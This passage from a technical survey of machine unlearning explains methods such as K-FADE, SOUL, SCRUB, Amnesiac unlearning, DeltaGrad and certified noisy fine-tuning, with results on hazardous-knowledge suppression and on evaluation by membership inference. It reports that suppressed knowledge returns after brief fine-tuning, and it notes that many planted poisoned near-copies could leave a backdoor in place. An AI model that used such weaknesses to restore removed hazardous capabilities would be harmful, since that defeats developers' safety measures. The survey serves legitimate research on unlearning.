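The two findings are compatible, but the distinction matters for unlearning. Suppose a network learned to recognise a rare bird from ten photographs, and the developer deletes five. Retraining would probably make the network less sure about the other five. In the question that Bae and colleagues describe, the network's confidence about those five should stay the same, even though the deleted photographs helped to produce it. An influence update can therefore be an excellent answer to that question and still leave some of the forget set's influence in place. It would also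 preserve whatever the network had learned from corrupted examples in the retain set.

Influence estimates can still be useful for ranking examples, since finding those with unusually large effects does not require an accurate prediction of retraining.

### K-FADE: going uphill without disturbing the rest

McKinney and colleagues built an unlearning method for language models called K-FADE ("K-FAC for Distribution Erasure"). It takes a few steps that raise the loss on the forget set, using the retain set's curvature to choose the steps that change the model's other predictions least.

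Let $\delta$ be the change in the weights and $g$ the gradient of the forget set's loss. For a small change, that loss rises by about $g^\top\delta$. To measure the effect on the retain set, McKinney and colleagues use *KL divergence*, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they separate. Before the step, the divergence between the old and new predictions is zero, its lowest possible value, so it has no slope and the curvature determines how it grows:

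$$\mathbb E_{\text{retain}}[\mathrm{KL}]\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta.$$

The developer wants the largest $g^\top\delta$ for a fixed amount of disturbance, $\delta^\top G\delta=\alpha^2$. At the best $\delta$, no small shift that keeps the disturbance constant can raise the forget set's loss any further. This happens when $g$ points in the same direction as $G\delta$, so $\delta$ must be a multiple of $G^{-1}g$. The limit on disturbance then sets the length:

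$$\delta=\alpha\,\frac{G^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top G^{-1}g}}.$$

Suppose a model has two weights. The retain set's curvature is 100 for the first and 1 for the second, and the forget set's gradient is 1 for both. Moving each weight by 0.5 raises the forget loss by about 1, with an estimated KL divergence of 12.6. The K-FADE step raises the loss by the same amount but moves the high-curvature weight by only 0.0099 and the other by 0.99, which reduces the estimated divergence to 0.495.

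For each step, the developer fits a K-FAC or EK-FAC curvature estimate to the retain set at the current weights, adds damping, and computes $g$ from a new part of the forget set. McKinney and colleagues change only the "up" and "down" projections in the feed-forward layers, the matrices that expand the data passing through a layer and shrink it again. These hold 52% of the weights in the language model Mistral-7b. They found that including the forget set in the curvature estimate generally harmed the model's other behaviour more than using the retain set alone.

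K-FADE moves in the same direction as the Newton step for a convex model, with the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. The derivation for the convex case also gives the length of the step, which the developer has to choose in K-FADE by setting $\alpha$.

### Results on hazardous knowledge

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, tests whether a method can suppress knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. McKinney and colleagues used Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion weights. They took four steps on biology papers, then four on cybersecurity texts. The retained data was 4,000 Wikipedia passages, with other cybersecurity texts added for the last four steps. They compared K-FADE with two established methods, RMU and ELM. RMU disrupts the network's internal activity on hazardous text, and ELM trains the model towards harmless replies.

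| Model | Biology questions | Cyber questions | MMLU | Fluency (out of 10) | KL divergence on other instructions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 64.3% | 44.7% | 58.4% | 7.20 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8% | 27.3% | 56.7% | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4% | 27.1% | 57.5% | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1% | 27.7% | 57.2% | 6.91 | 0.029 |

The three methods reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions to similar levels, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. K-FADE changed the model's answers to 30,000 everyday instructions about 45% less than RMU did, even though McKinney and colleagues had not used those instructions to estimate the curvature.

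These results provide little evidence of how closely K-FADE approximates retraining, because nobody knows which training data Zephyr learned the hazardous facts from, and the experiment included no retrained model. By Yoon and colleagues' definition, this is suppression rather than unlearning. The model also behaved strangely on topics close to the target subject. When asked the ordinary biology question of how a virus enters a cell, it produced a string of brackets and word fragments.

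### Results against a retrained model

TOFU, the Test of Fictitious Unlearning, allows a comparison with retraining. Researchers fine-tune a language model on questions and answers about invented authors, then try to make it forget some of those authors. They can obtain the retrained model by fine-tuning another copy on only the questions and answers about the remaining authors.

McKinney and colleagues took a single K-FADE step on Llama 2, which has seven billion weights. The table gives results for forgetting 10% of the authors. SimNPO is a recent method that lowers the probability of the forget set's answers by ordinary gradient training, and SOUL is an earlier curvature-based method. *Forget Quality* is the p-value of a statistical test comparing how strongly the unlearned and retrained models prefer true answers to false ones, so a value near 1 means the test found little difference.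 *Utility* combines nine measures of performance on everything else. The last two columns give ROUGE scores.

| Model | Forget Quality | Utility | Overlap with answers on retained authors | Overlap with answers on forgotten authors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| SOUL | $6\times10^{-14}$ | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

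When the forget set was 5% of the authors, K-FADE reached a Forget Quality of 0.87 and a utility of 0.57, compared with 0.63 and 0.51 for SimNPO.

K-FADE's Forget Quality is impressive, but it doesn't fully match retraining. The retrained model reproduced the answers about retained authors almost word for word, with an overlap of 0.98, while K-FADE's overlap fell to 0.52. This loss looks much smaller in the combined utility score. K-FADE also answered some questions about forgotten authors with broken repetitions of a name, where the retrained model gave a fluent wrong answer.

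The choice of step size also favours the method. McKinney and colleagues tried sizes between 0.0025 and 0.011 and reported the model with the highest product of Forget Quality and utility. Calculating Forget Quality requires the retrained model, so a developer using K-FADE to avoid retraining could not choose the step size this way. They would need to choose it on a smaller test case and hope that the best setting carried over.

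### Run time, fine-tuning and guarantees

Fitting the full EK-FAC estimate on TOFU took about as long as fine-tuning the model again on the data. K-FAC and EK-FAC fitted to fewer retained examples were both faster and lost little or no quality. On the larger forget set, SimNPO took about as long as EK-FAC fitted to 900 examples and slightly longer than K-FAC. Once the developer has the curvature and the forget set's gradient, trying other step sizes or amounts of damping takes very little time.

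K-FADE would compare much better with retraining if the forget set came from pretraining, since repeating the original training run takes far more compute than fine-tuning on a few thousand questions. But McKinney and colleagues tested approximate retraining only on fine-tuning data, so K-FADE's accuracy on pretraining data is unknown.

Further training can undo the effect. When McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned the models from the WMDP experiment for 200 steps, nearly all the lost performance on biology questions returned. K-FADE resisted training on Wikipedia text better than RMU and ELM did, but was still vulnerable to training on related, non-hazardous biology papers. Such a short run probably didn't teach the subject from scratch, so most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights.

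A developer who keeps control of the model can repair some of this damage cheaply. They store the difference between the unlearned and original weights and add it again after fine-tuning:

$$w_{\text{repaired}}=w_{\text{fine-tuned}}+(w_{\text{unlearned}}-w_{\text{original}}).$$

This lowered performance on the biology questions again, even for models that McKinney and colleagues had fine-tuned on the forget set itself. K-FADE's update transferred better than RMU's or ELM's. The approach does not protect a model whose weights are public.

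McKinney and colleagues say K-FADE has no formal guarantee because they don't know how much error comes from treating the network as linear and assuming that training had converged. They also say their setting doesn't cover people who withdraw permission to use their data. A developer who suppresses unwanted outputs can settle for less forgetting to keep the model useful, but someone with a right to deletion has no reason to.

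### SOUL and the diagonal approximation

SOUL, which Jia, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, turned the single influence update into a long series of small ones. At every step, the developer combines the aim of raising the loss on the forget set with that of keeping it low on the retain set, then updates the weights with Sophia, an optimiser that uses diagonal curvature. Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur (2025), in *SIMU*, write the update as

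$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_t}{\max(\gamma h_t,\epsilon)},1\right).$$

Here $m_t$ is a running average of the gradient, $h_t$ is a running average of its square, and $\eta$ is the step size. The constants $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$ prevent division by very small curvatures, and clipping limits how much any one weight can change.

K-FADE needs fewer steps because each step uses a much better estimate of curvature on the retain set. SOUL's estimate uses only recent batches and ignores interactions between weights. McKinney and colleagues tested the effect of the curvature estimate on Phi-1.5, a smaller language model, by changing only that part of K-FADE. With a diagonal estimate, the model could still reach a high Forget Quality, but only after much greater damage to its other behaviour. K-FAC and EK-FAC performed about equally well.

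SOUL works if the developer wants to suppress answers, but not if the aim is to match a model retrained without the forgotten data. Agarwal and colleagues found that using Sophia instead of an ordinary optimiser reduced the overlap with answers in TOFU's forget set from 0.52 to 0.02, while the overlap on retained answers hardly changed (0.61 and 0.60). However, the retrained model in McKinney and colleagues' experiment had an overlap of 0.41, while SOUL's model replied to questions about forgotten authors in unrelated Cyrillic characters. This went far beyond forgetting, which explains the model's tiny Forget Quality.

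Agarwal and colleagues tried to limit the harm by updating only the attention layers and the feed-forward neurons that seemed most responsible for the forgotten answers. On Llama 2, overlap on retained answers rose from 0.60 to 0.67, but the share of forgotten questions that the model answered exactly also rose, from 10% to 20%. The combined score stayed almost the same, at 0.796.

### Attempts to avoid the curvature calculation

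Even an approximate Hessian can take too long to compute. In *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that an older method based on Fisher information took two to eight times as long as retraining. Their own method does not use the Hessian.

They begin by comparing the effects of deleting an example and adding an imaginary one with the opposite gradient. The influence formula gives the same result for both, so the inverse Hessian cancels when they set the two effects equal. They then learn the imaginary example with a single gradient step and add a correction from the retain set $R$:

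$$w=\hat w-\eta\left(\sum_{i\in R}\nabla\ell_i(\hat w)-\sum_{i\in F}\nabla\ell_i(\hat w)\right).$$

By this argument, adding one example would have the same effect as deleting the other, but calculating that effect still requires the Hessian. Using a single step size $\eta$ assumes that the loss is equally curved in every direction. At a true minimum, the two sums are equal and opposite, so the correction only doubles the step and adds no information about the retain set.

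With 5% of CIFAR-10 as the forget set, the method took 19 seconds on ResNet-18, compared with 424 for retraining, and test accuracy was within half a percentage point of the retrained model's. But Liu and colleagues also ran a *membership inference attack*, which tries to identify the examples a model trained on. Its success rate on the forget set differed from the rate for a retrained model by 20 percentage points. On SVHN the difference was only 3 points. The method also requires an extra penalty on large gradients during the original training, so it isn't designed for models already trained in the ordinary way.

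Another way to save time is to reuse an earlier update. Thakur and colleagues first calculate an ordinary influence step $\delta_z$ for example $z$. To remove a similar example $x$ afterwards, they repeat that step with a different length:

$$w_x=w_z+\frac{1+\rho}{1-s_z}\,\delta_z,$$

where $w_z$ denotes the weights after the first removal, $\rho$ is the correlation between the inputs $x$ and $z$, and $s_z$ measures the influence of $z$ on itself.

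The formula has a serious problem. If $x$ and $z$ are identical and each has little influence, removing one should change the weights about as much as removing the other, but the formula makes the later step twice as long. Even if the inputs are completely uncorrelated, the later step still repeats the whole of the earlier one. This happens because the derivation uses the Hessian of the whole dataset instead of that of $x$ alone.

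The correlation also ignores labels. Two nearly identical pictures with different labels can have opposite gradients, so applying the update computed for one to the other could move the weights in the wrong direction. This makes the method especially risky for removing mislabelled data.

Thakur and colleagues report that the shortcut was 82 times faster than an ordinary influence update, taking 2.07 milliseconds instead of 169.54. They measured this on a linear regression of house prices with eight inputs, a model small enough for exact deletion. On larger models, they measured how well the shortcut agreed with ordinary influence updates and how closely its accuracy matched a retrained model's. On CIFAR-10, agreement with ordinary updates fell from 99% after five deletions to 76% after 50, and the score for matching the retrained model, where higher is better, fell from 0.92 to 0.60. They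 also present a membership attack success rate of 0.660 as evidence of good forgetting, although they define lower rates as better and the two rival methods in the same comparison had lower rates, 0.489 and 0.590.

*When unlearning is free* (Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes skipping examples that hardly affected the model. The developer ranks the training set by estimated influence, drops the lowest-ranked examples from the forget and retain sets, and runs any unlearning method on the remaining examples. The examples dropped from the forget set keep whatever influence they had on the model.

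Across several datasets, this reduced unlearning time by up to about 50% with little change in accuracy. When Kleiman and colleagues shortened only the forget set, unlearning time fell by an average of 14% for removing whole classes from CIFAR-10 and 3.5% for smaller categories in CIFAR-100. Membership attacks succeeded about as often as before. For one leading unlearning method on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 50.9% with the full forget set and 50.7% after skipping the examples in the lowest 60% of the ranking.

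Calculating the ranking can take far more time than it saves. The slowest version took 25,537 seconds on CIFAR-10, or about seven hours. Removing a class took about 20 seconds less with the shortened forget set, so the calculation would save time overall only after some 1,260 such requests. A faster version uses gradients that the developer recorded during training and adds almost no time, but it isn't available for a model that came without those records.

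Examples with little individual influence can also matter a great deal together. If a dataset contains 50 near-copies of a photograph, removing all of them may change the model considerably, even though removing any one changes almost nothing because the model can learn the same thing from the other 49. Kleiman and colleagues saw a similar limit when they retrained image models without the examples that had the lowest estimated influence. Accuracy on the removed examples held up until about 2,000 were gone, then fell rapidly under most methods of estimating influence. An attacker who plants many similar poisoned examples could produce this pattern, and a developer who skipped each one as harmless would leave the backdoor in place.

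## Continuing or replaying training on the retained data

Influence updates estimate the weights that retraining would have produced. A developer can instead start from the old weights and continue ordinary training on the retain set, which requires no estimate of curvature. This *fine-tuning* relies on *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned from data that no longer appears in training.

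### Why forgetting can be slow

Catastrophic forgetting usually happens when a network is trained on unfamiliar data. Here the network has already been trained on the whole retain set and probably fits it well, so the gradients are small. With the standard classification loss, the gradient with respect to the correct class's output is $p-1$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of that class. A new network with ten classes starts with $p$ near 0.1 and a gradient of about −0.9. For a trained network with $p=0.999$, the gradient is −0.001, about 900 times smaller.

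The retained data may also be unrelated to what the network should forget. In the earlier regression example, a word that occurred only in the deleted example had a weight of 0.909, so during fine-tuning only the penalty on large weights can reduce that weight. With a step size of 0.1, each step shrinks the weight by 1%, and after 100 steps it is still 0.33. Without the penalty, fine-tuning would never change it.

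Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh measured how quickly a ResNet-18 forgets data when it is fine-tuned on the rest (*Amnesiac Machine Learning*, 2020). They call this "naive retraining", although it starts from the old weights. After ten passes through the rest of CIFAR-100, the network was still about 40% accurate on the data it was supposed to forget. On MNIST, they removed the digit 3 and then tried to reconstruct a typical 3 from the network. The reconstructions were still somewhat recognisable after ten passes.

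Traces of individual examples faded faster. A membership inference attack identified 97% of the deleted examples before fine-tuning, 9% after one pass of fine-tuning, 6% after two and none after three. The original training took ten passes, so fine-tuning saved time by this measure, but the CIFAR-100 experiment suggests that it sometimes saves none.

Fine-tuning has an advantage over methods that only erase. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-class task in which half the labels are wrong. A network that fits this data would be only about 50% accurate on new examples, but one retrained on the correctly labelled half should do much better. To match the retrained network, an unlearning method has to learn the real difference between the classes as well as forget the wrong labels. Fine-tuning can do this because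 it trains on the retain set, which contains the correct examples, but it also reinforces any errors that remain there.

A small test by Zhang, Xia and colleagues also favours fine-tuning. They removed a class of specially altered pictures from a CIFAR-10 network, then changed the weights slightly to see how easily the network could recover knowledge of that class. The fine-tuned network behaved much like a retrained one, but networks unlearned with an influence update or by raising the loss on the forget set did not.

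### Changing only the last layers

Goel and colleagues propose two variants that need less compute and freeze the early layers of the network. CF-k ("catastrophic forgetting") fine-tunes the last $k$ layers on the retain set. EU-k ("exact unlearning") gives those layers new random weights and then trains them. If $k$ covers the whole network, CF-k is ordinary fine-tuning and EU-k is full retraining.

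EU-k may need as many passes over the retain set as retraining, because its new layers start untrained. Each pass takes less computation, however, since the developer does not calculate gradients for the frozen layers. If the training examples stay the same between passes, the developer can also compute the frozen layers' outputs once and reuse them. CF-k starts from trained layers, so the developer can stop after fewer passes, but more of the forget set's influence may remain.

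In both variants, the frozen layers keep whatever they learned from the forget set. To measure this, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of some examples between two classes, trained a network, and then tried to unlearn the swapped examples. Changing only the last layer removed a small fraction of the information about the forget set. Frozen layers don't have this problem if they come from a public model that was never trained on the forget set.

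### Pushing the model away from the forget set

Training on the forget set again can speed up forgetting. Graves and colleagues gave the examples in this set random wrong labels and continued training. The network lost nearly all its ability to recognise them within two passes on CIFAR-100, and the membership attack found none of them after one. But a model retrained without these examples would not have learned wrong labels for them, so its predictions could be quite different.

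SCRUB, which Kurmanji and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the original model's predictions instead of false labels. It changes the weights so that the new model disagrees with the original on the forget set and agrees with it on the retain set. In outline, it minimises

$$\mathbb E_{\text{retain}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{new})\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{forget}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{original}\,\|\,\text{new})\big],$$

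together with the ordinary loss on the retain set. The two aims pull against each other in the weights that the forgotten and retained examples share, so SCRUB alternates between them, as *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes. Steps on the forget set push the new model away, and steps on the retain set repair the damage.

Each full round takes one pass over the retain set, and the developer chooses the number of rounds. SCRUB saves time only if this number is well below the number of passes in the original training.

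SCRUB's objective gives the developer no way to tell when the model has forgotten the right amount. Suppose the forget set contains a picture of a cat, and the retain set contains thousands like it. A model retrained without that picture would probably still recognise the cat, but SCRUB keeps lowering the new model's agreement with the original on it. If the developer stops too late, the new model may be unusually inaccurate on the forgotten examples, which could reveal what they were.

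### Subtracting recorded updates

Amnesiac unlearning, the main proposal of Graves and colleagues, uses records from the original training. The developer logs which examples were in each batch and how much the batch changed the weights. To forget an example, the developer subtracts every update from a batch that contained it:

$$w'=\hat w-\sum_{b\in B_F}\Delta_b.$$

Here $\Delta_b$ is the change that batch $b$ made, and $B_F$ is the set of batches that contained forgotten data. The subtraction needs no pass over the retain set, though the model may need a little fine-tuning afterwards.

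Subtracting the updates made on deleted data does not remove all of its influence, because later updates also depended on it. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards a number. The numbers are 2, 10 and 4, so the weight goes to 1, then 5.5, then 4.75. To make the model forget the 10, the developer subtracts the second update, which was 4.5, and gets 0.25. But training on only 2 and 4 would have given 2.5.

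The error comes from the third update, which was −0.75 because the 10 had pushed the weight above 4 and the update had to lower it. Without the 10, the third update would have been +1.5. The subtraction leaves the weight as far below the correct value as the original weight was above it.

The method also removes the contributions of retained examples that shared a batch with a forgotten one. If a developer trains on 50,000 pictures in batches of 100, each pass has 500 batches. Deleting one picture affects 0.2% of the batches, but deleting 100 random pictures affects about 18%. Graves and colleagues found that accuracy stayed close to its original level when they removed up to 1% of the batches, but fell quickly beyond that. The developer in this example would reach 1% after about five random deletions. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning*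 (2024) notes that larger batches also reduce accuracy on the retained data, presumably because each batch contains more retained examples.

Brief fine-tuning can repair this damage. When Graves and colleagues removed about 6% of the batches on CIFAR-100, accuracy on the other data fell but soon recovered. The network immediately lost its ability to recognise the forgotten data, and the membership attack found none of the deleted examples even before fine-tuning.

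Storage is the main cost. Each update is as large as the model, about 45 megabytes for ResNet-18 at four bytes per weight. Storing the updates from ten passes of 500 batches would take about 224 gigabytes. Graves and colleagues argue that storage usually costs less than retraining, but this seems doubtful for such a small network. At the prices Bourtoule and colleagues quoted, storing these updates would cost nearly $6 a month. Retraining ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took Liu and colleagues about seven minutes, which would cost around 3 cents at the lowest quoted price for a graphics processor.

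Developers can shrink the log by keeping updates only for batches whose data might need deleting. Zhang, Pan and colleagues describe a version that stores one total per batch, summed over all training passes. With ten passes, this reduces storage tenfold, but each batch must contain the same examples in every pass. They also suggest putting the examples most likely to be deleted in the same batches, so that a group of deletion requests affects fewer updates.

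### Reconstructing the path that retraining would take

DeltaGrad (Wu, Dobriban and Davidson, 2020) corrects the later updates. It restarts from the original initial weights and replays the training run step by step without the deleted data. It saves computation by estimating most of the gradients.

During the original training, the developer stores the weights $w_t$ and the average gradient $\nabla L(w_t)$ at every step. At the same step of the replay, the weights $w'_t$ are slightly different. The developer estimates the gradient there from the stored one and an approximate curvature $B_t$:

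$$\nabla L(w'_t)\approx\nabla L(w_t)+B_t(w'_t-w_t).$$

The developer then computes the forgotten examples' gradients exactly and removes them. If $m$ of $n$ examples are in the forget set $F$, the update is

$$w'_{t+1}=w'_t-\frac{\eta}{n-m}\left[n\nabla L(w'_t)-\sum_{i\in F}\nabla\ell_i(w'_t)\right].$$

In the three-number example, the original third step had a gradient of 1.5 at a weight of 5.5. The replay reaches that step with a weight of 1, which is 4.5 lower. The curvature is 1, so the estimated gradient is $1.5-4.5=-3$. Moving the weight by half of this gradient, in the opposite direction, adds 1.5 and gives the correct final weight of 2.5.

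The curvature of real losses changes, so the estimate drifts. DeltaGrad computes exact gradients for an initial period and at regular intervals afterwards. It estimates the curvature from these steps by comparing how much the weights and gradients differ from those in the original run.

If DeltaGrad computes an exact gradient at every fifth step, it needs a little over a fifth as many passes over the retain set as retraining. The measured speed-ups were smaller, because estimating the curvature and moving data to the graphics processor also take time. Wu and colleagues deleted up to 1% of each dataset and obtained these results:

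| Model and data | Interval between exact gradients | Largest speed-up |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression, RCV1 (news articles) | 10 steps | 6.5 |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 5 steps | 2.6 |
| Logistic regression, Covertype | 5 steps | 2.0 |
| Logistic regression, HIGGS (particle physics) | 3 steps | 1.6 |
| Two-layer neural network, MNIST | 2 steps | about 1.4 |

DeltaGrad closely matched retraining. After 100 deletions, made one at a time, its logistic regression weights were between about 15 and 3,400 times closer to the retrained weights than the original weights were. Its test accuracy was also nearly identical to that of retraining, but this is weak evidence of a match on HIGGS, a two-class task where even the retrained model was only about 55% accurate.

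For smooth, strongly convex losses, Wu and colleagues prove that the error shrinks faster than the deleted fraction $m/n$ as that fraction falls, while the original model's distance from the retrained one is of order $m/n$. Their bound for training in batches of size $B$ has an additional term related to $B^{-1/4}$, so it is tighter for large batches. They used batches of more than 10,000 examples for logistic regression and left smaller batches to future work.

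Neural networks do not meet the convexity condition, so Wu and colleagues used estimated gradients only where the loss appeared locally convex. They computed exact gradients elsewhere and throughout the first quarter of training. With exact gradients at half of the remaining steps, the replay must do at least 62.5% of the original gradient work, so it can be at most 1.6 times as fast as the original training.

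DeltaGrad stores both weights and gradients, so its log would be twice the size of Amnesiac unlearning's. It would take up about 450 gigabytes for ResNet-18 trained for 5,000 steps. The log is far more practical for logistic regression on RCV1, where the model has about 47,000 weights and each step needs less than half a megabyte.

### Removing an example with one gradient

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, derived a correction that needs no log of the training run. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is ordinary training in small batches. If the weights do not move far, every gradient is close to what it would have been at the initial weights $w_0$. After $t$ steps,

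$$w_t\approx w_0-\eta\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\nabla L(w_0;\text{batch}_i)+\text{terms that depend on curvature}.$$

In the first sum, each example contributes once per pass and has no effect on the others. To forget example $x$ after $E$ passes with batches of size $b$, the developer adds its contributions back:

$$w'=w_t+\frac{\eta E}{b}\nabla\ell(w_0;x).$$

This takes one gradient and no pass over the retain set, but it leaves out the deleted example's effect on later updates. In the three-number example, it gives a weight of −0.25, which is further from the correct weight of 2.5 than the original 4.75. If each step moved the weight only 1% of the way towards the number, the correction would remove nearly 99% of the deleted number's effect.

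Thudi and colleagues estimate the error as

$$e=\eta^2\,\sigma\,\lVert w_t-w_0\rVert\,\frac{t-1}{2},$$

where $\sigma$ measures the average curvature of the loss. The error is therefore larger when training takes more steps, uses a higher learning rate, moves the weights further or encounters a more curved loss. Computing the largest missing terms would require at least one Hessian-vector product for almost every training step. With batches of one example, this would take about as much work as retraining.

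Developers can reduce the error in advance, during training. Thudi and colleagues did this by adding a penalty on the spread of the network's outputs, which kept the weights closer to their starting point. For a pretrained language model classifying film reviews, the penalty reduced the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights from 4.35 to 0.57, while accuracy stayed at about 92.1%. ResNet-18 lost more accuracy on CIFAR-10. Reducing the estimated error from 132 to 98 lowered accuracy from 77.1% to 73.2%, and reducing it to 11.5 lowered accuracy to 34.7%.

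The estimate closely tracked the measured distance from retraining, with correlations above 0.9 in several tests. However, the retrained model in these tests skipped only one batch, and it shared any first stage of training on the full dataset with the original model. Removing an example from every pass of a long training run could therefore leave a larger error.

Thudi and colleagues also tested Amnesiac unlearning in 27 set-ups and found almost no relation between the deleted example's membership risk and the distance from the retrained weights. The correlations were −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100. The failed membership attack in Graves and colleagues' experiment is therefore weak evidence that the subtraction came close to retraining.

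### A guarantee for convex models

For a strongly convex loss, fine-tuning with added noise can provide a certified guarantee of the kind described earlier. The method in *Descent-to-Delete* takes a few gradient steps on the remaining data after each deletion, then adds random noise to the weights before publishing them. The noise hides how far the weights still are from the new minimum.

Suppose each gradient step halves the distance to the minimum, and deleting one example moves the minimum by at most $s$. Five steps reduce the distance to at most $s/32$. After the next deletion, the distance is at most $s+s/32$, and five more steps again divide it by 32. The error after these steps stays below $s/31$ however many deletions follow. Guo and colleagues' Newton method requires retraining when its accumulated error exceeds a set limit, but taking five gradient steps after each deletion can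 continue indefinitely.

Fine-tuning needs fewer steps than retraining because the old minimum is already close to the new one. If each deletion takes $I$ passes over the data, retraining to the same accuracy takes about

$$I+\ln\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon n}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

passes, ignoring constant factors. With a million examples, 100 weights and $\varepsilon=1$, the logarithm is about 11.5. Five passes per deletion would thus compare with 16 or 17 for retraining.

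The basic version of the algorithm in *Descent-to-Delete* keeps the noiseless weights secret and starts the next deletion from them. Anyone who obtained those weights might be able to detect the deleted data. The developer can avoid this by starting from the published weights, but the number of passes then grows with the logarithm of the number of deletions. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the paper gives only a version with secret weights.

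### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, obtained a guarantee without assuming that the loss is convex or even smooth. The developer first scales the old weights down, if necessary, so that their length is at most $C_0$. Each step then uses a gradient $g_t$ from the retain set, limited to length $C_1$, and adds random noise $\xi_t$:

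$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\big(\mathrm{clip}(g_t)+\lambda w_t\big)+\xi_t.$$

To see why this works, imagine running the same steps from a model that trained only on the retain set. The two starting points are at most $2C_0$ apart. Both runs use the same retained data, and the limit on gradients means that each step can push them apart by at most $2\eta C_1$. Enough noise makes the two results hard to distinguish. Without the penalty ($\lambda=0$), the required variance for $T$ steps is

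$$\sigma^2=\frac{9\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2T}\left(C_0+\eta C_1T\right)^2.$$

Spreading the noise over more steps reduces the amount needed at each step, until the possible drift between the runs outweighs the benefit. The best number of steps is $C_0/(\eta C_1)$. A second version limits the norm of the weights, instead of the gradients, at every step.

The developer can then fine-tune normally for as long as necessary without weakening the guarantee, because fine-tuning uses none of the forgotten data. As with Sekhari and colleagues' method, the guarantee is relative to the same noisy procedure started from a retrained model, not to ordinary retraining.

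Koloskova and colleagues deleted a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a network with 20,000 weights, using $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.00001$. The noisy stage took fewer than 100 steps, so most of the computation was ordinary fine-tuning. The table shows how many passes each method needed to reach a given accuracy. "Noise once" adds all the noise in one step before fine-tuning.

| Target accuracy | Retraining | Noise once | Limited gradients | Limited weights |
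|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The saving fell from as much as half at 30% accuracy to about a fifth at 50%, and all these accuracies are low for CIFAR-10. The researchers also tried unlearning only a three-layer classifier on top of a frozen public network. The version with limited gradients reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in nine passes, about 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, it reached 60% in 32 passes, while retraining took 34. Training with differential privacy never exceeded 20% on CIFAR-100, even with a much weaker guarantee.

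It is also unclear how much of the original model survives. In one CIFAR-10 run, accuracy fell almost to zero during 30 noisy steps, then overtook that of retraining after about one pass of ordinary fine-tuning. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that the network had kept useful information. But with their reported settings, $\eta=0.01$ and $\lambda=50$, the penalty halves the weights at every step, so 30 steps would shrink the original weights by a factor of about a billion. The noise may instead have produced a better random starting point than the usual one. Running the same steps from random weights would test this.

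The problem is harder in larger networks because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) builds on the same method but adds noise to different parts of the weight space in turn, to limit the damage.

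## Testing whether the result matches a retrained model

Most unlearning methods for neural networks have no proven guarantee, so developers have to test how close the result comes to a retrained model. Researchers usually run these tests on networks small enough to retrain for comparison. They also have to choose what to compare, and several common choices can make a poor method look good.

### Comparing accuracy, weights and outputs

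The simplest measure is accuracy on the forget set. Low accuracy doesn't always mean successful forgetting, because the right value depends on what the developer deleted, as Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. If the forget set contains every picture of a dog, a retrained model will get them all wrong, because it never learned that class. If the forget set is a random sample of all the pictures, the retrained model should still get most of them right, so an accuracy of 0% would be a clear failure.

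Yoon and colleagues describe the same mistake in tests of language models. TOFU provides a retrained model for comparison, but several later papers omitted the comparison and counted any failure to reproduce the forgotten answers as success. MUSE, a benchmark built on news articles and books, uses a retrained model to measure privacy leakage. For memorised text, however, it treats less overlap with the original as better, regardless of how much overlap a retrained model would produce.

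Researchers also measure the distance between the weights of the unlearned and retrained models. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) object that this distance is hard to interpret for neural networks. Two units in a layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing any of the network's outputs, yet the weights may then be far apart. Training is also random, so two retrained models can be far apart.

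Comparing predictions avoids the problem of swapped units, but predictions also vary between training runs. The developer needs many unlearned and retrained models to separate the method's effect from this variation.

### Why a weak attack flatters a method

Membership inference tests whether an unlearned model matches a retrained one by giving an attacker the unlearned model and an example, and asking whether the example came from the forget set or from data the model never trained on. Both sources are equally likely. If unlearning exactly reproduces retraining, no attacker can be right more than half the time. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) limits the attacker's accuracy under certified unlearning to at most $\tfrac12e^{\varepsilon}+\delta$, or about 55% when $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta$ is negligible.

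A successful attack shows that the unlearned model differs from a retrained one, but an attack can also fail because it is weak. Most earlier papers on unlearning used what Hayes and colleagues call population attacks, which apply the same rule to every example, such as guessing "forgotten" whenever the model's confidence in the correct label is above 80%.

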